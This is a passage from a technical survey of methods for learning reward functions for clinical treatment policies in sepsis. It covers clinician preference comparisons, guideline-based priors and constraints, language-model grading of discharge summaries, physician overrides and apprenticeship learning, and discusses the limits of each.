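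When only one group's feedback was unreliable, the weight shifted almost entirely to the other group. When both were unreliable, it stayed near one half. But in all four conditions examined, the predictions were most accurate with a weight of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The program had learned to agree with the more reliable group, which made its predictions somewhat less accurate. The study also tests less than its aim suggests, because both groups' feedback consisted of distorted versions of the same true outcome, so the simulated conflict came from error and bias. When patients would accept more nausea than their doctors would, there is no true answer to tune the weight against.

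### Is disagreement a signal?

Halpern and colleagues object that standard reward learning treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one truth, even though they may reflect values that the system ought to respect. The earlier finding that physicians and patients ranked most pneumonia outcomes differently supports this objection. If it applies to a panel of clinicians, their disagreements should recur when they see the same pair again, persist when they all have the same information, and predict their answers to new pairs.

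The retinopathy data pass the first test only in part, because the three experts mostly disagreed with each other no more than they disagreed with themselves. The remaining disagreement could come from the stable differences in cut-offs that the other retinopathy studies describe. Those differences matter for deciding when to treat, but they concern a threshold and give little information about which of two patients is worse. The low agreement between the 11 consultants' models could reflect lasting differences in judgement or the instability of models trained on only 60 cases.

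The largest body of evidence is HealthBench, a dataset in which physicians judged whether chatbots' answers to health questions met given criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the judgements, and the choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

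This is evidence against a few strict or careless raters causing most of the conflict, but it does not show that the physicians shared the same values. The 81.8% includes both slips and any tendency of particular physicians to react differently to particular cases, which is where differences in values would appear. The analysis can't separate the two without repeated judgements by the same physician.

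Missing or unclear information was more strongly associated with disagreement than medical uncertainty was. When a question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for questions without uncertainty. When the uncertainty was medical, the odds were almost the same as for those questions (1.01 times). Missing information still explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but it is the part that study designers can address. They can add the missing facts to the case or let judges answer that they need to know more, whereas a statistical model fitted afterwards can't supply those facts.

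The case for keeping disagreement is therefore strongest for differences that persist when clinicians judge the same pairs again. Keeping those differences requires recording each clinician's individual answers, because they can't be recovered from a majority label. Researchers can still average the answers later.

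## Using clinical guidelines as a prior

A panel of clinicians can supply a few hundred comparisons, some of which will conflict. Clinical guidelines contain judgements that larger groups of experts have already agreed on, often supported by trial evidence. Researchers can generate more comparisons from a guideline's severity stages and add them to the clinicians' answers. They can also turn the guideline into a prior on the reward's weights, a starting assumption that the clinicians' answers then revise. Or they can use it as a hard constraint, which bars the policy from some treatments however high their learned value.

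### Comparisons generated from stages of sepsis

The early model for this approach is a severity score for sepsis that Dyagilev and Saria (2015) built in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*. They, too, argued that experts find comparing easier than scoring, but no clinician compared any pair for the study. A computer did it, using the 2013 guideline of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international programme that publishes recommendations on sepsis care. The guideline distinguishes four stages:

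| Stage | Main criteria as coded in the study |
|---|---|
| None | At most one of the four SIRS signs |
| SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome) | At least two of: abnormal temperature, heart rate above 90, fast breathing, abnormal white-cell count |
| Severe sepsis | SIRS, a recorded infection and at least one sign of organ failure, such as lactate above 2.0 |
| Septic shock | Severe sepsis with systolic blood pressure below 90 for at least 30 minutes |

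The data came from 16,234 adults in MIMIC-II, an earlier version of the Boston database. For each of the six possible pairings of the four stages, Dyagilev and Saria drew 2,000 random pairs of time points by computer and automatically marked the time point at the higher stage as worse. They used these 12,000 comparisons for training and drew another 12,000 from different patients for testing. On average, they could grade fewer than 40% of a patient's entries with the guideline, because its criteria require recent measurements.

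The score *g* maps 45 features of a patient's state to a number that is higher for sicker patients. Apart from some technical smoothing, fitting it means minimising

$$L = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{O}\max\{0,\;1-[g(x_{\text{worse}})-g(x_{\text{better}})]\} + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{S}\left[\frac{g(x_{i+1})-g(x_i)}{t_{i+1}-t_i}\right]^2$$

*O* is the set of comparisons, and the first term is a margin ranking loss with a minimum gap of 1. *S* contains consecutive entries from the same patient, and the second term penalises fast changes in the score between them. The parameter λ sets the weight of this smoothness penalty.

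| Score | Test pairs in the guideline's order |
|---|---|
| Learned, with regression trees | 94.6% |
| Learned, as a weighted sum | 86.0% |
| APACHE II, a general intensive-care score | 68% |
| SOFA | 63% |

The table overstates the advantage of the learned scores, because the same guideline was used to generate the training pairs and to determine which answers were correct. APACHE II and SOFA were not designed to reproduce the guideline's stages. The learned scores could not copy the rules exactly, because their inputs left out some of the information behind the stages, such as mentions of sepsis in discharge notes. But those inputs did include most of the measurements that the rules use.

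The stages are also too coarse for many of the comparisons a panel would be asked to make. Patients A and B both have an infection and a lactate above 2.0 throughout. If both show two SIRS signs and vasopressors keep their systolic pressure at 90 or above, both have severe sepsis by the study's rules, so the guideline generates no comparison between them. The stages do not show whether either patient was treated well.

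### How smoothness adds detail between the stages

A score could satisfy every generated comparison by taking the value 0 for the first stage, 1 for the second, and so on, but it would then add nothing to the guideline. The smoothness term penalizes such a score. If a patient deteriorates steadily over five hours and enters the next stage during the fourth, a score that copies the stages jumps by 1 in that hour, for a penalty of 1² = 1. A score that rises by 0.2 every hour also rises by 1 in total, but its penalty is only 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. To rise gradually, a score has to follow the underlying measurements instead of the stage.

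Dyagilev and Saria checked this on an invented disease with two measurements, temperature and white-cell count. They also gave the algorithm the stage itself as an input. The learned score relied on the stage alone when smoothness had little weight, and increasingly on temperature and white-cell count as they raised that weight.

On the sepsis data, a smoother version of the tree-based score ordered 93.8% of the test pairs correctly, so smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly. But smoothing assumes that the disease changes gradually. Dyagilev and Saria note that sepsis doesn't change within minutes while many heart conditions can, and a heavily smoothed score would understate a sudden collapse. Smoothing also only fills in the gaps between stages, and checking whether it does so as clinicians would requires clinicians' comparisons of patients within the same stage.

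### When a hospital changes its treatment habits

Severity scores are often trained to predict death or another bad outcome, and treatment distorts them. If doctors always treat a dangerous sign in time, few patients who show it die, and an algorithm trained on their outcomes will score the sign as harmless. Confounding by indication is a related error, in which a treatment looks harmful because sicker patients receive it.

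Dyagilev and Saria used the invented disease to test whether comparisons avoid the problem. Temperature tended to rise in half of the simulated patients, and white-cell count in the other half. Patients died when either measurement reached the top of a ten-step scale, unless treatment brought it down first. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict death within ten time steps. They trained the ranking scores on generated pairs in which the worse state had one measurement at least two steps higher and the other no lower.

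Each result below is an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who dies scores higher than one who survives. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Treatment during training | Treatment during testing | Predicting death | Ranking, weighted sum | Ranking, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.974 |
| High temperature, 30% chance per step | None | 0.769 | 0.973 | 0.981 |
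| High temperature, 30% chance per step | High white-cell count, 30% chance per step | 0.510 | 0.978 | 0.996 |

The ranking scores held up because the comparisons did not refer to outcomes. But the rule that generated the comparisons was correct by construction, since a higher temperature or white-cell count did bring simulated patients closer to death. The experiment therefore shows that correct comparisons still work when treatment habits change. If a guideline ranked patients wrongly, its error would also carry over to every hospital.

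Two further tests used real patients. Among 587 people who went into septic shock, 70% to 75% had a higher score in the last six hours before shock than in the six hours before that, depending on the version of the score. The score's trend improved after 75% to 84% of the 81 fluid infusions given for low blood pressure. This second result is weaker than it looks, because doctors give fluid when a patient's pressure has just fallen, and some of those patients would have improved anyway.

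### Anchoring physicians' ratings to symptoms

Researchers can also generate comparisons from physicians' own ratings and use objective measurements to correct for noise in those ratings. *Aligning Subjective Ratings in Clinical Decision Making* (Pick, Ginzel and colleagues, 2020) does this for psoriatic arthritis, a joint disease that develops in some people with psoriasis. Physicians had rated disease activity in 391 patients from 0 to 100. Differences of up to 15 points on such scales can be ordinary variation, so the researchers compared only patients whose ratings differed by at least 15 points. They then fitted a weighted sum of symptoms and laboratory values to the order within each pair.

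The new score detected the disease better than the physicians' raw ratings did, and it needed fewer than 25 measurements on average. The reference was a physical examination, which probably drew on some of the same swollen and tender joints that went into the score, so this comparison wasn't fully independent. Raising the threshold from 10 to 40 points cut the number of measurements from 31 to 6 and hardly changed detection, so the choice of 15 points was not critical.

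The same filter would suit a panel that grades whole hospital stays, but it discards the close cases, where a treatment policy most needs guidance.

### A prior on the weights

A prior can also act directly on the reward's weights. The usual form adds a penalty to the loss for each weight that moves away from the value the guideline implies:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \sum_k \frac{(w_k - w_k^0)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}$$

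Here $w_k^0$ is the guideline's value for weight *k* and $\sigma_k$ expresses how uncertain that value is. In the earlier reward for Patients A and B, with a lactate weight of 0.4 and the NEWS2 weight fixed at 1.0, the model gives the answer "B went better" a probability of 27%. If a clinician then gives that answer and σ = 1, the best-fitting lactate weight rises to 1.14 and the probability of "B" to 70%. If σ = 0.1, they rise only to 0.42 and 28%. The choice of σ therefore determines how much the clinician's answer changes the model, and someone has to make that choice because guidelines don't supply a σ.

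It is safer to use a guideline to set the sign of a reward weight. Few clinicians would dispute that a rise in lactate is bad, other things being equal, and constraining the sign of its weight prevents a reward learned from a small dataset from favouring such a rise.

### When the prior outvotes the judges

The strength of a prior is easier to see when the guideline's recommendation is expressed as pseudo-comparisons, which are imaginary answers added to the clinicians' real ones. Suppose the guideline counts as 10 answers about treatment courses A and B, 9 of them for A. Twenty clinicians then compare the pair, and 8 choose A. A's share is 8/20 = 40% from the clinicians alone, but (9 + 8)/(10 + 20) = 57% with the prior, so the fitted ranking puts A first although most of the clinicians chose B.

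| Pseudo-comparisons, 90% for A | Share for A with the 20 real answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 20 | 65% |

At a strength of 10, the pair would need more than 40 real answers, split in the same proportion, before B ranked above A. A panel with three judges per pair could not put B ahead using that pair's answers alone. Even if all three chose B, A would keep 9/13 = 69%. Noise models that discount careless answers don't solve this problem, because the prior outweighs careful answers too.

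Whether that is wrong depends on what the guideline is based on. An 8–12 split among 20 people is weak evidence, and a large trial in favour of A should outweigh it. But many recommendations rest on little evidence. In the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the panel graded the certainty of the evidence behind many of its statements as low or very low. Pseudo-comparisons based on such a statement largely reflect the judgement of other clinicians, who never saw the patients in question.

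Generated comparisons raise the same issue on a larger scale. If 12,000 of them are added to a panel's 400 answers, they make up 97% of the data. Most will have little effect, because another pair comparing shock with no sepsis barely changes a model that already ranks shock above no sepsis by a wide margin. But where the generated comparisons conflict with the panel's answers, they will outweigh them because there are so many more. Giving each generated pair a weight of 1/120 would make the whole set count as 100 answers.

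### Guidelines as hard limits

A hard constraint restricts the policy without changing the reward function. It can act during learning, when value iteration maximizes over only the treatments the guideline allows, or afterwards, when a filter removes forbidden treatments from the finished policy. Filtering afterwards is simpler, but the filtered policy may still choose a treatment whose high value depends on a forbidden treatment following it.

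Den Hengst, Otten and colleagues (2024) tested both versions on mechanical ventilation in *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care (Extended Abstract)*. Both chose safe settings more often than the unrestricted policy, with little loss in estimated return. Much of the gain in safety comes from the design, because the filter removes settings that break the guideline. The researchers also rewarded the policy for bringing patients into states the guideline describes as desirable, but this had no positive effect. Such extra rewards can even do harm by changing which policy is learned. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out that the SOFA–lactate formula may do this, because it doesn't have the potential-shaping form that leaves the best policy unchanged.

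Few recommendations are firm enough to serve as limits. The 2026 sepsis panel recommends against starch solutions for resuscitation, with high certainty, and a program could reasonably rule them out. For patients in septic shock, the panel also suggests at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, which is 2,100 ml for a 70 kg patient. It makes this suggestion with low certainty and notes that clinicians should consider the individual patient. Patient A received 200 ml in the first four hours and patient B received 1,500 ml, so if treatment began at hour 0, a strict limit would have forbidden what both patients' doctors did. After the initial fluid, the panel accepts either a generous or a sparing approach, depending on the patient, so a program would have no limit to enforce.

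### Guidelines change, and patients differ from the average

Within a few months of Dyagilev and Saria's study, an international task force abandoned the definition of sepsis that the study had used. In *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016) redefined sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. They dropped the term "severe sepsis" as redundant and said it was misleading to describe a continuum from sepsis through severe sepsis to shock. They also cited data from Australia and New Zealand showing that one in eight intensive-care patients with an infection and new organ failure had fewer than two SIRS signs.

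This last finding shows an error in the generated pairs. Under the study's rules, a patient with failing organs and only one SIRS sign belongs to the stage "none", so the computer would rank that patient as less sick than someone with a fever and a fast pulse. Other parts of the old order still hold, because septic shock is still the most dangerous form under the new definition. The new criteria for shock are a need for vasopressors and a lactate above 2 despite adequate fluids, so A and B would probably both move from severe sepsis to shock.

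Sepsis guidance has continued to change. The 2016 task force introduced qSOFA, a quick bedside score, to spot patients at risk. The 2026 sepsis panel instead prefers NEWS, NEWS2, MEWS or the older SIRS criteria for screening, and NEJM Clinician describes qSOFA as less sensitive. Of the 129 statements in the 2026 guideline, 46 are new. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) also gave SOFA new thresholds. Anyone who uses a guideline as a prior should therefore record its version and keep the comparisons generated from it separate from the clinicians' answers, so that a later team can replace the generated comparisons.

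Guidelines also describe groups of patients. Some set different targets for different groups. For septic shock, the 2026 panel recommends an initial mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg for adults in general but suggests 60–65 mm Hg for patients aged 65 and over. A reward function that omits age can't represent that difference, and no rule covers every combination of other illnesses an 81-year-old might have. If a clinician departs from the guideline for a good reason, a model with a strong prior will treat the choice as an error.

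### Why agreement with a guideline proves little

A reward built from a guideline tends to agree with it, which is easy to mistake for validation. *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (2019) lists Dyagilev and Saria's work among the models that achieve high accuracy on stages defined by a guideline. Even their test on septic shock is only partly independent, because the guideline's criteria also determined who counted as being in shock. In that test, the learned score predicted shock within 48 hours with an AUC of 0.88, against 0.62 for APACHE II.

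Agreement with clinicians can mislead in the same way, because clinicians who follow guidelines will make choices similar to those of a policy trained on guideline goals, whether or not those goals are the right ones. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), rewarding the correction of immediate circulatory problems, a goal similar to those in sepsis guidelines, led to policies closer to clinicians' usual treatment than rewarding survival did.

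Still, with small datasets, having no prior is often worse. If three judges all choose A, the best Bradley–Terry fit for that pair alone is an infinite difference in returns. Adding one pseudo-comparison in each direction reduces the estimate to a 4-in-5 preference for A. A panel that compares 40 pairs of whole stays can't determine 48 separate weights, so the weights will depend partly on something other than the panel's answers. A guideline is a better basis for that part than the arbitrary details of an optimisation procedure. Generated comparisons can also be useful in modest numbers. Dyagilev and Saria report that about 150 comparisons were enough to match the accuracy of APACHE and SOFA at ranking severity.

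Refitting the reward with the prior removed, halved and doubled shows how much the prior influences the result. In the example above, A overtakes B at a prior strength of 5, and any report that A went better should include that number. For policies, the influence can be measured by counting the patients whose recommended treatment changes across these refits. A fair test of accuracy uses clinicians' comparisons held out from the fit, especially on pairs that the guideline doesn't rank or ranks differently from the panel. The prior adds information if it improves predictions on those pairs, but adds little beyond the guideline if it improves them only on pairs the guideline already ranks.

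### Rewards from guideline decision paths

Work on language models has moved from severity stages to the reasoning steps in guidelines. Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, turned 841 guideline documents into 2,793 small programs. A program for the blood-pressure rule above, for example, would take a patient's age and return the target. The researchers ran the programs on invented patients to produce questions with known answers. Some questions were about how the recommendation would change if one fact changed. The researchers first trained a language model on worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each final answer that matched the program's output and 0 for other answers in the required format.

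Average accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 58.9%. Shen and colleagues then added a second reward for reasoning that another language model judged consistent with the guideline, and accuracy fell to 56.2%. On guidelines kept out of training, the model recommended the right action in 68% of cases. According to two automated judges, only about 60% of its explanations followed the guideline's conditions to the right action, so some correct recommendations rested on faulty reasoning.

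Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) examined why rewarding adherence can reduce accuracy in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*. Several paths through a guideline may justify the same decision, so a model that must imitate one reference path loses credit for valid alternatives. A path can also follow the guideline without answering the question about the patient. On a cancer benchmark, training on answers alone gave an accuracy of 78.0 and a guideline-adherence score of 53.1, both out of 100. Adding one reference path per case raised adherence to 71.3 but cut accuracy to 64.0.

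Their method, GUIDER, generates four candidate paths per case and gives more weight to those that cover more of the reference path. The process reward, $R_{\text{path}}$, measures how far the model's own path overlaps with these candidates. The total is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{answer}}\,R_{\text{path}}$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with a path reward of 0.5 earns 1.1, while a wrong answer earns nothing however closely its reasoning follows the guideline. GUIDER reached an accuracy of 82.5 and an adherence of 73.5. The overlap is a simple count of shared words, so the method can miss two descriptions of the same clinical step.

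A reward for treatment trajectories could use the same gate, giving credit for following a guideline only when clinicians also judge that the treatment went well. In GUIDER's main test, however, the correct answers came from guidelines too. The gate there penalises a wrong answer even when the path to it is plausible, but an answer that follows an outdated guideline can still pass. Bhatt and Zitnik warn that models trained this way can give fluent but outdated recommendations.

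## Taking preferences from records instead of asking clinicians

A small panel of clinicians can judge a few dozen pairs of whole hospital stays, while hospital databases contain tens of thousands of stays. Several research groups have therefore derived comparisons from existing or computer-generated material instead. They fit the reward in much the same way, but it then reflects preferences other than a panel's.

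| Source of the comparisons | What decides which course is better | Verdict on Patients A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | A language model's grade of a summary written after the outcome | A, because B died |
| Overrides of software advice | The treating doctor's choice between two treatments for one patient | None, because each comparison concerns a single patient |
| Records of septic shock | Whether the patient went into shock | None, because both would count as having shock |
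| A goal applied in a simulator | A rule such as "survival beats death" | A, if survival is the goal |

### Grading discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital or dies, a doctor writes a summary of the illness, the treatment and the patient's final condition. Tan and colleagues treat this text as an implicit judgment of the stay. They took 25,370 intensive-care stays for sepsis from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston database, and had the language model GPT-OSS-120B grade each summary. The model, which had no special training for the task, read the narrative parts of the summary along with the patient's dialysis status, initial SOFA score and length of stay.

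| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died abruptly or early, perhaps avoidably |
| 2 | Died after a long or inevitable decline |
| 3 | Survived with severe lasting organ failure, or left for a hospice |
| 4 | Survived and is recovering, but with significant illness remaining |
| 5 | Survived with a good recovery |

The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how much each summary revealed about sepsis treatment. This score, called task relevance, was meant to be low when other conditions dominated the stay. In the paper's example, a patient with low blood pressure received two coronary stents and a change of heart-failure drugs. The model rated the task relevance at 0.82, which seems too high.

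Nobody compares two patients at any point. The prompt asks for an absolute grade, and a computer then pairs stays with different grades and marks the higher one as preferred. This brings back the cut-offs between categories that comparisons are supposed to avoid. For a preferred stay *i* and another stay *j*, the loss is

$$L = \operatorname{mean}\Big[w_{ij}\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,m_{ij}-(R_i-R_j)}\big)\Big] + \lambda\operatorname{mean}\big[r^2\big]$$

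$$w_{ij} = \Delta_{ij}\,\eta_i\,\eta_j, \qquad m_{ij} = m_0 + b\,\Delta_{ij}$$

Here Δ is the gap between the grades, η is task relevance, and $m_0$ and *b* are constants. The last term of the loss keeps the rewards small. With a weight *w* of 1 and a margin *m* of 0, the first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. When the grades are further apart, the margin requires a larger difference in returns, and the weight makes the pair count for more.

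Suppose A scores 5 and B scores 2, with relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8. The weight is (5 − 2) × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16. If the margin is 1.5 and the current returns are 2.0 and 1.0, the pair adds 2.10 to the loss, compared with 0.31 under plain Bradley–Terry, and its gradient with respect to the reward is five times as large.

The reward function is a neural network that takes 48 measures of the patient's state and the levels of fluid and vasopressor. After fitting it, Tan and colleagues apply a hyperbolic tangent to limit each step's reward to between −1 and 1. They note that this preserves relative order, but that is only guaranteed for single steps, not for totals. For example, rewards of 3 and 0 have a higher total than rewards of 1.4 and 1.4, but after the transformation the totals become 1.00 and 1.77. The policy may therefore train on a reward that ranks some trajectories differently from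 the reward learned from the comparisons.

The summary also covers the whole hospital stay, while each trajectory covers at most 72 hours, from a day before the sepsis diagnosis to two days after it. B's death on day 9 would count against the treatment given in the first days even if a mistake on day 6 had caused it.

### What the grades measure

Three clinicians on the research team graded 150 of the summaries on the same scale.

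| | Between clinicians | Model and clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Grade: weighted kappa | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| Grade: identical | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Grade: at most one apart | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Task relevance: weighted kappa | 0.684 | 0.661 |

The model applied the scale about as consistently as the clinicians did. The high kappas partly reflect the weighting, which penalises a one-grade disagreement only a sixteenth as much as a disagreement between 1 and 5. More importantly, the clinicians read the same summaries and followed the same written definitions as the model. Their agreement shows that the model can use the scale, but not that clinicians would choose this scale to judge treatment, or that they would reach the same judgement from the 72 hours of data that the reward function uses.

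The scale places every death below every survival, so B's treatment ranks below that of any patient who lived, however well B's doctors treated B. About 15% of the patients died, so about 26% of randomly drawn pairs would match a death against a survival, and the outcome alone would decide those comparisons.

The distinction between grades 1 and 2 comes closest to judging care, because the description of grade 1 mentions deaths with "potentially modifiable elements". But the prompt also lists frailty, advanced cancer and organ failure on arrival as reasons to choose grade 2, so a frail patient's death can score higher than a previously healthy patient's death after identical treatment. Similarly, a dying patient discharged to a hospice gets a 3, a higher grade than one who dies in hospital, although the study's own measure of discharge outcomes gives both the lowest rank.

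Grades 4 and 5 do distinguish between survivors, but whoever wrote each summary already knew how the stay ended. A doctor writing about B after day 9 may describe the early treatment as a struggle against a hopeless illness, but could have described the same twelve hours as a prompt rescue if B had gone home. The method learns the researchers' scale as a language model applies it to a doctor's retrospective account.

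### Checking the learned reward against outcomes

The learned reward rose with the grade on held-out stays (rank correlation 0.63). Tan and colleagues then compared it with hand-written rewards by correlating each patient's total reward with several outcomes. Each table cell gives the correlation in Boston, then in a second dataset from Amsterdam.

| Reward | Days without organ support | Time to end of shock | Death | Vasopressor dose |
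|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | 0.48 / 0.74 | −0.22 / −0.36 | −0.57 / −0.69 | −0.30 / −0.45 |
| Death only | 0.38 / 0.68 | −0.08 / −0.27 | −0.64 / −0.76 | −0.15 / −0.11 |
| SOFA–lactate | 0.30 / 0.67 | −0.03 / −0.20 | −0.63 / −0.72 | −0.08 / −0.11 |
| NEWS2 | 0.22 / 0.60 | −0.12 / −0.26 | −0.48 / −0.56 | −0.17 / −0.34 |
| Learned from shuffled grades | −0.06 / −0.04 | 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.12 / 0.06 |

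The first column shows the number of days in the first week on which the patient was alive without vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis. The learned reward does better than the others on that measure and on the duration of shock, though its lead over the death-only reward in Amsterdam is small.

The learned reward's correlation of −0.57 with death is nearly as strong as it could be for a score without ties. When 15% of patients die, ranking every survivor above every patient who died gives a correlation of only about −0.62. The reward therefore largely measures survival, with some further detail about recovery.

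The reward function's highest correlation in Boston, 0.59, was with discharge destination, ranked from home (best) to hospice or death (worst). This correlation is partly circular, because the language model read the discharge destination before grading. The correlation with vasopressor dose is also hard to interpret, because the reward function takes the dose as an input and sicker patients receive higher doses.

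For the control in the last row, the researchers shuffled the grades among the patients and refitted the reward. The correlations nearly disappeared, so the fitting procedure alone does not create them. The control can't show that the grades measure treatment quality, because a label that recorded only death or survival would pass it too. Removing task relevance made a modest difference, lowering the correlation with days free of organ support from 0.48 to 0.44.

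The Amsterdam data came from 4,404 patients treated between 2003 and 2016. They lacked some of the Boston measures, so Tan and colleagues refitted the reward to the Boston data using only the shared measures, then applied it unchanged to the Amsterdam data. The reward carries over to intensive care in another country. However, the test didn't include grades of the Amsterdam stays, so it compares the reward with outcomes, not with anyone's opinion of the treatment.

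The fitted reward penalises high doses in patients with a SOFA score below 5 and favours moderate doses over minimal ones in patients above 15. A policy trained on it gives little treatment to mild cases and more to severe ones. To evaluate the policy, the researchers measured how far doctors' doses were from its recommendations and related that distance to outcomes, adjusting for age, severity and other baseline measures. Each standard deviation of distance was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support, compared with 0.64 for the SOFA–lactate policy and 0.62 for the death-only policy. It was also associated with 62% higher odds of death, about the same as for the other two policies.

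These are associations, and doctors may depart furthest from a low-dose policy when patients are sicker than the adjustment accounts for. For a policy that recommended doses at random, patients whose treatment was further from the recommendations had 0.21 *more* days free of organ support, which was also a significant result.

### When doctors override the software

A doctor who overrides a program's recommendation and chooses another treatment has also made a comparison. Both treatments are for the same patient at the same moment, and the doctor does not yet know the outcome. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes training reward functions on these overrides. The researchers work for the company Altitude, and the idea came from its live system for managing chronic disease. They present a framework without results and say that tests of its predictions are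 under way.

Overrides are plentiful. According to a review the paper cites, doctors dismiss between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Singh and colleagues estimate that 50 clinicians could produce 500,000 to 750,000 recorded responses in six months. The difficulty is that doctors override advice for reasons that often have nothing to do with its quality:

| Type of override | Reason | What the system should revise |
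|---|---|---|
| Context | The doctor knows something the record omits, such as that the patient isn't taking the tablets | Its description of the patient |
| Judgement | The doctor has the same facts and disagrees | The reward function |
| Workflow | The doctor agrees but has no time during this visit | Nothing |
| Protocol | A clinic rule requires something else | Its description of the setting |
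| Capability | The doctor lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | Its estimate of the doctor's capability |

Doctors rarely state which type applies, so a classifier has to estimate the probability of each type from the doctor's earlier overrides, colleagues' choices, and what the doctor did instead of following the advice. A modification, such as halving a dose, also indicates that the advice was nearly right and in which direction to correct it.

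The preference model is Bradley–Terry with a sensitivity that depends on the clinician. The probability that the clinician prefers treatment *a′* to the recommendation *r* is

$$P(a' \succ r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\kappa)\,[R(s,a',c)-R(s,r,c)]}}, \qquad \beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa$$

where *s* is the patient's state, *c* is the organisation and its payment contract, and κ is the clinician's capability in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1. Answers from more capable clinicians have more influence on the reward.

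Singh and colleagues want this term to prevent what they call suppression bias, the loss of advice that is correct but difficult to follow. In their example, software recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure. Of 50 clinicians, 35 have little experience with the drug (κ of about 0.2) and refer the patient to a cardiologist. A system that weights all clinicians equally learns to prefer referral and stops recommending the drug.

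Whether the correction works depends on the constants β₀ and β₁. Suppose each answer counts in proportion to β, and the other 15 clinicians have the maximum capability of 1. With β₀ = 0.2 and β₁ = 0.8, the 35 overrides weigh 35 × 0.36 = 12.6 and the 15 acceptances weigh 15, so the drug narrowly stays ahead. With both constants at 0.5, the overrides weigh 21 and the drug still loses. In this example, the drug stays ahead only if β₁ is more than 2.5 times β₀. The framework is therefore robust to suppression bias only for suitable constants, although the paper describes it as robust by construction.

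Estimating κ is harder. The method alternates between rating clinicians with the reward held fixed and refitting the reward with those ratings held fixed. It rates clinicians as more capable the better the reward predicts their choices. An expert who rightly rejects standard advice will therefore look incapable at first, and a clinician who always accepts the advice will look highly capable as long as the reward agrees with it. Per-judge sensitivities in a panel have the same weakness.

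Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity. Their safeguard is to check the finished reward against patients' outcomes and start again if treatments with higher reward are associated with worse results. They warn that this requires careful causal analysis, because patients whose doctors override the advice may differ from other patients.

The paper lists further dangers that the capability term does not remove. Highly rated clinicians may share a bad habit, which the weighting then amplifies. Once the system stops showing a recommendation, clinicians can't accept or reject it, so no new data can reveal that dropping it was a mistake. The override rate would fall, and the system would appear to be working well. As a remedy, the paper suggests occasionally showing some low-ranked recommendations and comparing the system's advice with guidelines.

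If the framework works as intended, the reward will represent the preferences of the clinicians the system rates as capable. It will also depend on how their organisation gets paid, because *R* includes the contract and the same treatment can be worth more under one contract than another. Singh and colleagues defend this by arguing that payment for good outcomes encourages good decisions. Altitude's deployment uses such contracts, so the company has a stake in that argument.

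### Contrasting successful and failed courses

Methods that imitate doctors have usually discarded failures. As *Smart Imitator* recounts, early versions copied every recorded action, and later ones copied only the actions that led to successful outcomes. Failures can be informative too, if doctors acted differently in similar situations that ended well. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, uses this contrast to learn from records of septic shock. The method, called CCHAL, works in five steps:

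1. A model that predicts shock gives each stay a quality rank between 0 and 1.
2. A statistical procedure spreads that rank over the decisions in the stay, so that similar treatments of similar patients get similar credit.
3. For each decision, the program finds the 15 most similar moments among patients who avoided shock and the 15 most similar among patients who didn't, and measures how differently the doctors acted.
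4. The program learns to imitate the successful stays, with most weight on decisions that earned high credit and on which the two groups differed.
5. A Bradley–Terry model fits a reward that ranks successful stays above failed ones.

Step 3 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two groups act identically and 1 when they never choose the same action. Suppose doctors can either treat or wait, and they treated in 12 of the 15 similar moments among the successes but 3 of the 15 among the failures. With the method's smoothing for small numbers, the divergence is 0.21. If they treated in 12 of 15 moments in both groups, the divergence is 0 and the decision does not count in step 4, even if it was important for the patient.

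Clinicians defined failure, but no clinician judged a stay. The definition uses a rule from two sepsis experts, under which a patient has septic shock if their blood pressure stays low or they receive a vasopressor. *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions* (2023), which introduced CCHAL's predecessor THEMES, had already used this rule. Islam combines it with diagnosis codes. Patients A and B both received vasopressors from the start, so with matching codes both would count as failures and the method would never compare them.

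The rule also counts a treatment as a bad outcome. If a doctor gives a vasopressor early and keeps the patient's blood pressure from falling, the patient is still labeled as having gone into shock. The model therefore learns to prefer trajectories that avoid the label, which may not be the ones that avoid harm.

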